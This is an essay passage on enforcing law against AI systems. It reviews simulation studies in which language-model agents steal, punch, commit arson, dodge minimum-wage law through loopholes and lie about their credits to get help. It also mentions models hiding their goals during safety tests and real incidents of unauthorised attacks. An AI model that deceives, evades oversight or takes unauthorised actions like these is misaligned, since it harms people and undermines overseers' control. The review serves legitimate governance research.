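AI developers have some means of control that company directors lacked. Directors of the Dutch company might wait a year for an answer from Asia, while the operator of an AI system can record its actions as they happen and may be able to stop it. Developers can also try to change the system's motivations, which Carlsmith calls motivation control. He distinguishes this from option control, which means limiting what the system can do. Company directors could not retrain a governor, but they had some of both kinds of control because they could choose whom to hire and how many guns to send.

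Neither advantage is certain to work. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models hid their goals during safety tests. And records prevent harm only if someone is willing to act on them. The Mpoko company recorded its own use of cartridges, but nobody acted on those records until French investigators came. An AI company that profits from its system's misconduct may be just as slow to look at the logs.

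### What weak governance could mean for AI

Even a country with excellent police can lack a way to enforce the law against an AI. Salib and Goldstein write that under current law, an AI system is its owner's property and has no legal duties of its own. If an AI agent steals, a court can punish only the people or companies responsible for it. This may be enough while they control the system, because the threat of a fine gives them a reason to supervise it. If they have lost control of it or nobody can find them, the fine does not stop the AI. A system that had copied itself onto computers in several countries would be in much the same position as a company operating on the Putumayo with its registered office in London.

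Enforcement would be partisan if a government could stop an AI's misconduct but chose not to, perhaps because it depended on the developer for military technology or tax revenue. Hiring more inspectors would then achieve little. A government could also delegate force to an AI by putting it in charge of weapons or policing. It would then need a practical way to withdraw that authority, which would be difficult if its forces had come to rely on the system.

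Enforcement will often be patchy rather than absent. In the earlier worked example, a fairly weak state could make force unprofitable long before it stopped fraud. An acquisitive AI there would therefore be more likely to deceive people or steal quietly than to attack them. It could also keep each theft too small to be worth punishing. If a thousand copies each took 10, their victims would lose 10,000 in total, but no single theft would justify an investigation unless the authorities treated all the copies as one offender.

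## Experiments with AI agents under weak or absent enforcement

Researchers have begun to test parts of this argument by putting AI agents in simulated towns and workplaces where they can trade, steal or attack. The agents are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text. Each one receives a written prompt that describes its situation and goals, and responds with an action.

Such agents differ from the calculating AI in Thompson's model. They learned from human writing how people behave, and their developers then trained them to follow instructions and avoid harm. They may therefore respond to incentives less consistently than a company that cares only about money.

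### Simulated people and the threat of prison

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, on 10,000 invented personal profiles. Each profile listed details such as age, education, income, drug use and gang involvement, based on statistics from four countries. The models had to predict what the person would do in a tempting situation. In one of the three situations, someone who craves luxury sees an expensive handbag in a shop window and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. In another, the person has a chance to hit a stranger with a bottle in a bar, and in the third, to accept money for sex.

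The researchers varied the expected punishment over six levels, which for theft ran from no legal consequences to more than seven years in prison. Qwen predicted far more crime when the prompt ruled out any consequences, and less as the punishment grew, which fits the economic argument. In a rich country labeled Country A, predicted crime reached zero in all three situations at the fourth level, which for theft meant one or two years in prison. The levels differed mostly in severity, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of the chance of getting caught.

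When the prompt did not mention punishment, Qwen predicted that 1.16% of people in Country A would steal the bag. The official theft rate there is 1.35%, and Wang and colleagues treat the match as a sign of realism. But the prediction is the chance of stealing in one tempting moment, while the official rate is the number of recorded thefts per person, so the match may be partly luck. Llama predicted that 36% of people in one developing country would hit the stranger with the bottle, against an official assault rate of 0.01%. Qwen also seems to have relied on stereotypes, since every thief it predicted in Country A was a drug user. The experiment mainly measures how the models predict human offenders would act, which may differ from how the models would act themselves.

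### A company and three workers

The second part of *Law in Silico* is closer to the history of companies. The model DeepSeek-Chat played a company and its three workers in an isolated town, and language models also acted as judge, legislator and referee. Each worker initially earned 30 units an hour for a 40-hour week. The company's prompt described it as a "strategic AI core" whose only mission was to increase the company's capital, and allowed it to break the law if the reward outweighed the risk. The company could not fire anyone. The company and the workers each acted twice a month for four months, and the researchers ran the simulation six times under each legal system.

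With no law, the company cut wages and spending on safety. The workers went on strike, protested and damaged company property. At first this won them slightly better conditions than workers had in a town that started without laws but could pass them. The company then divided the workers by offering bonuses to some. It tried this eight times in six runs, and seven times fewer than two workers kept protesting. An index of the workers' welfare, which combined wages, hours, savings and safety, averaged about 59 without law and 68 where laws could develop. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only six runs and the scores varied widely.

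The company kept the same goal under new laws, and when the legislator closed one loophole, it looked for another. In one case, it set the wage at 29.5, just under the legal minimum of 30, and went back to the legal wage after the workers sued.

In the corrupt version, any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The company sued its workers about four times per run, compared with less than once under honest judges, while the workers' own lawsuits fell from seven to fewer than four. The company lengthened working hours and cut safety spending, and new laws helped it suppress protests. This small-scale partisan enforcement resembles the way American employers used injunctions against strikers. However, the company's prompt contained an extra passage in the corrupt version, so the model may have been responding to a hint as well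 as to its victories in court.

As Wang and colleagues describe it, the company's conduct was exploitation backed by lawsuits. They report no beatings or armed threats by the company, and the only physical force they describe was workers damaging property. The lawsuits were coercive only indirectly, as a mining company's eviction notice is.

This is weak evidence that the model would avoid violence. The company had no guards, and its profits depended on wages, hours and safety spending, so it had no obvious way to gain from violence. Abir, by contrast, had thousands of armed men and depended on villagers to collect more of its product than they would have without threats.

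### Five towns with the same rules

The technology company Emergence AI gave its agents explicit ways to use force. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Every town began with the same roles, rules and resources. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as talking, voting, publishing and paying one another, and could also punch other agents, steal their credits or burn buildings. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it reached zero.

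The rules banned violence, theft and arson, but there was no police force. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) notes that these had no effect. The agents could enforce the rules only by voting to penalise an agent or remove it from the town, which required 70% support.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes as a share of actions | Self-government | Confirmed deceptions |
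|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | Strong | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | Moderate | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | Little | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | Fragile | 12 |

The Grok town turned violent within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who hit back, and about an hour later a third agent threatened Anchor and stole its credits. All ten agents were dead within four days. Judging by the logs, they seem to have run out of energy, in some cases with credits left to spend, rather than killed each other. The GPT-5-mini agents also all died, though they committed very little crime, so survival is a poor measure of how peaceful a town was. Everyone in the Gemini town survived, but crime kept rising throughout the 15 days.

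The Claude agents committed no crimes and passed twelve measures within the first day, including a tax on inactivity. They also had the most confirmed deceptions, with 18, though this overstates the number of separate lies because a false claim sent to five agents counts five times. Some told other agents that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, but the town's records showed that they still had credits. These agents were attempting fraud and, like Wells Fargo's staff, cheated without using force.

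### Why disposition matters

The four single-model towns had the same rules, the same roles and no police, and differed only in the model that controlled the agents. Yet they behaved differently, so weak enforcement alone doesn't explain the violence. The model's disposition, its general tendency to act in certain ways, must have made a large difference. For example, the "risk researcher" committed no crimes in the Claude town, but 3.6% of its actions in the Grok town were crimes.

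In a simulation, researchers can replace the decision-maker and keep everything else the same. Company history offers no comparison as well controlled, because managers' scruples are hard to separate from their incentives.

The agents' dispositions also affected how much enforcement a town had. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, while the GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so two towns with the same powers of self-government could end up with very different institutions.

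An agent's behavior also seems to depend on the other agents in its town. Kade, a Claude agent, had the same role in the Claude town and the mixed town. In the Claude town, Kade committed no crimes in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora twice burned down Kade's home, and Kade responded with one threat and two thefts, all against Flora. These were only three of Kade's 4,122 actions there. Flora and another Gemini agent committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes.

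Grok agents were far less violent in the mixed town, where crimes made up 0.4% of their actions instead of 4.6%. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of less violent neighbours. But Grok played only three of the ten roles there. Gemini played Flora and the other frequent offender, as well as Anchor, which was prompted to "manufacture productive conflict". The change in roles could account for some of the fall.

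### Refusing crimes and punishing them

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town to test what would happen if something enforced the rules. They work at CoordX, a company whose software for recording and checking agents' actions was part of the test. They ran 79 simulations, each with ten agents and lasting two or three simulated days. All the agents used a newer Grok model, because the original Grok town had been so violent. The original program was not public, so they worked from its published prompts and logs and adjusted their version until a town without enforcement became violent.

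One study compared four arrangements, with five runs of each. In the first, nothing enforced the rules. In the second, agents could report crimes, and a report led to punishment if it was proven, with odds based on police statistics from New South Wales. In the third, a permanent record of every action made it possible to prove any genuine report. In the fourth, the software refused every attempted crime before it took effect. Anchor was by far the worst offender:

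| Arrangement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 191 |
| Punishment with uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 267 |
| Punishment with certain proof | 251 | 9 | 260 |
| Crimes refused in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine agents other than Anchor committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, and fewer still when proof was certain, as the economic argument predicts. The warnings in their prompts may have affected them more than the punishments did, because agents reported only 11 of the 260 crimes committed when proof was certain. The totals don't show a benefit from punishment because Anchor became more violent. Its prompt asked for conflict, and it treated a report as more conflict in its reasoning.

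Few agents reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to do so. When they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. Anchor still received 54 of the 57 punishments, and offenders typically committed their next crime within one simulated hour of a punishment.

Crime was still profitable. By the researchers' rough estimate, a successful act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence, which affected its pay, while a proven report lost it 210. If agents report a third of crimes and proof is certain, the expected penalty is about 69 points, less than the gain. The expected penalty would exceed the gain only if they reported more than 38% of crimes. The experiment therefore cannot show that a penalty large enough to make crime unprofitable would fail to deter it. It is also unclear how much the agents cared about the reward, because removing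 the effects of Influence made no clear difference to crime.

The software's refusals worked regardless of the agents' goals. Refusing a crime in advance is more like taking away a company's guns than like enforcement, and it covers only the acts that someone has thought to ban. In one run where the software allowed a limited amount of each crime, the agents reached the limit on intimidation and then switched to punching.

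The last study, of 20 runs, tested partisan enforcement. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation judge crimes. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes, it upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and it punished innocent agents on all 55 of its false reports. The same cheating achieved nothing when the other organisations could check every action for themselves. The researchers had scripted the cheating, so the study cannot show whether an AI would choose to corrupt a court. The affected agents did little beyond filing more complaints, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although they could have.

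Two of the researchers designed the CoordX record system, and all three designed its rules, so they had an interest in its success. They reduced this problem by publishing their hypotheses before the main runs and reporting every run.

### When the officers leave

A government may also stop enforcing its laws after a period of strict control. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) touches on this case in a simulation of traffic rules. PAVE is a decision procedure in which an agent judges the risks, benefits and legitimacy of breaking a rule before acting. The researchers tested it with four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini), using ten agents and five runs of each scenario.

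On the first day, a fire broke out in a café where eight of the agents had gathered, and the quickest way out crossed a red light. With no officers present, GPT-4o agents chose to break the traffic rules in 81% of their decisions during the fire. In a second version, officers stood at some of the junctions, and the agents obeyed them 94% of the time. At an exit without an officer, the agents broke the rules as often as before.

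On the second day, the officers and the fire were both gone, and agents broke the rules in 4 to 9% of decisions, almost the same rate as in the version that never had officers. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers' influence did not last. This is a weak test of withdrawn enforcement, because without the fire the agents had little reason to break the rules. A better test would have removed the officers while the fire was still burning.

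The agents' instructions also told them to treat the risk of detection as lower when an officer was further away, and close to zero when there was no officer. This partly explains why they broke the rules in 5% of decisions near an officer and 65% far from one. Their violation, crossing a road to escape a fire, is also very different from robbing a neighbour.

### Robbery and obedience in 2024

In an earlier experiment, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed nine GPT-3.5 agents in a world with no police and no rule against robbery. The agents could farm, trade, rob or give things away. The paper's title, *Artificial Leviathan*, refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape constant violence by submitting to a ruler.

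The victim of a robbery could resist or give in. If it resisted, the robber's chance of winning was:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(S₂ − S₁))

Here S₁ is the robber's strength and S₂ is the victim's. This is a version of the difference formula Hirshleifer proposed for conflicts, except that agents could not spend resources on weapons. The average strength was 0.7, so a robber with an unusually high strength of 1.1 would beat an average victim only about 60% of the time.

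A victim that gave in became the robber's permanent subordinate and could expect protection against others, much as in Lane's account of protection payments. In all four standard runs, the agents began by robbing one another and ended up under a single ruler.

The rules made this outcome likely. A subordinate could not leave its superior or refuse its demands, and if the superior gave in to another agent, so did the subordinate. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise. The agents did choose to rob and to give in. Hunger does not easily explain the robbery, because an agent could grow an average of five units of food a day on its starting land and needed only one. But the agents were also prompted to want pleasure and social status, so the robbery is poor evidence of what GPT-3.5 would do without such instructions.

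### Validity

Role-play is the most serious problem. A model that punches someone in *Emergence World* may be playing a character, much as a peaceful person may attack others in a video game. The prompt encouraged this by listing punching as a way to gain Influence, although it also called violence criminal. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only if "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Another model might have been just as violent if its training had made it as likely to follow such cues.

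The labels could also make a model look safer than it is. Each crime tool came with a warning that its use was criminal or illegal, and a well-trained model can avoid anything with such a label, but real opportunities to do harm rarely come with one. The Claude agents' false claims about their credits fit this worry, because the agents could lie in ordinary messages without using a crime tool.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but they published detailed figures for only one run per town. Ten agents running on the same model also can't be counted as independent tests, because they share its tendencies and react to one another. Results can vary widely between runs. In the first CoordX study, three Grok towns without enforcement had between 0 and 33 crimes. The broad contrast between the Claude and Gemini towns is therefore more reliable than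 the exact crime rates.

Newer models have since replaced those used in all of these experiments, and *Emergence World* used cheaper models even then. Dispositions can change considerably from one version to the next, so one model's behaviour is a poor guide to its successor's. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study of a 2026 incident in which an AI model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute. When researchers replayed the situation, the original model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for newer Claude models.

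The simulations also had no real stakes. Nobody suffered when one agent punched another, and a fine in imaginary credits may not deter a model. Real consequences might make agents more careful, or give them stronger reasons to take what they need. Agents have sometimes caused trouble outside simulations, as in the incident at the Institute and another in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems.

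Most of these experiments also provide little evidence about force as a way to gain resources. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, crime in the original *Emergence World* brought the offender nothing of value, so its violence had little in common with a company's decision to seize nutmeg or rubber. In a closer test, researchers would give the same model a goal that requires resources, let it choose between trade, fraud and force without labelling any of these as crimes, and make force the most profitable choice. They could then vary only the chance of punishment, over many runs, and see whether the model's choice changed.
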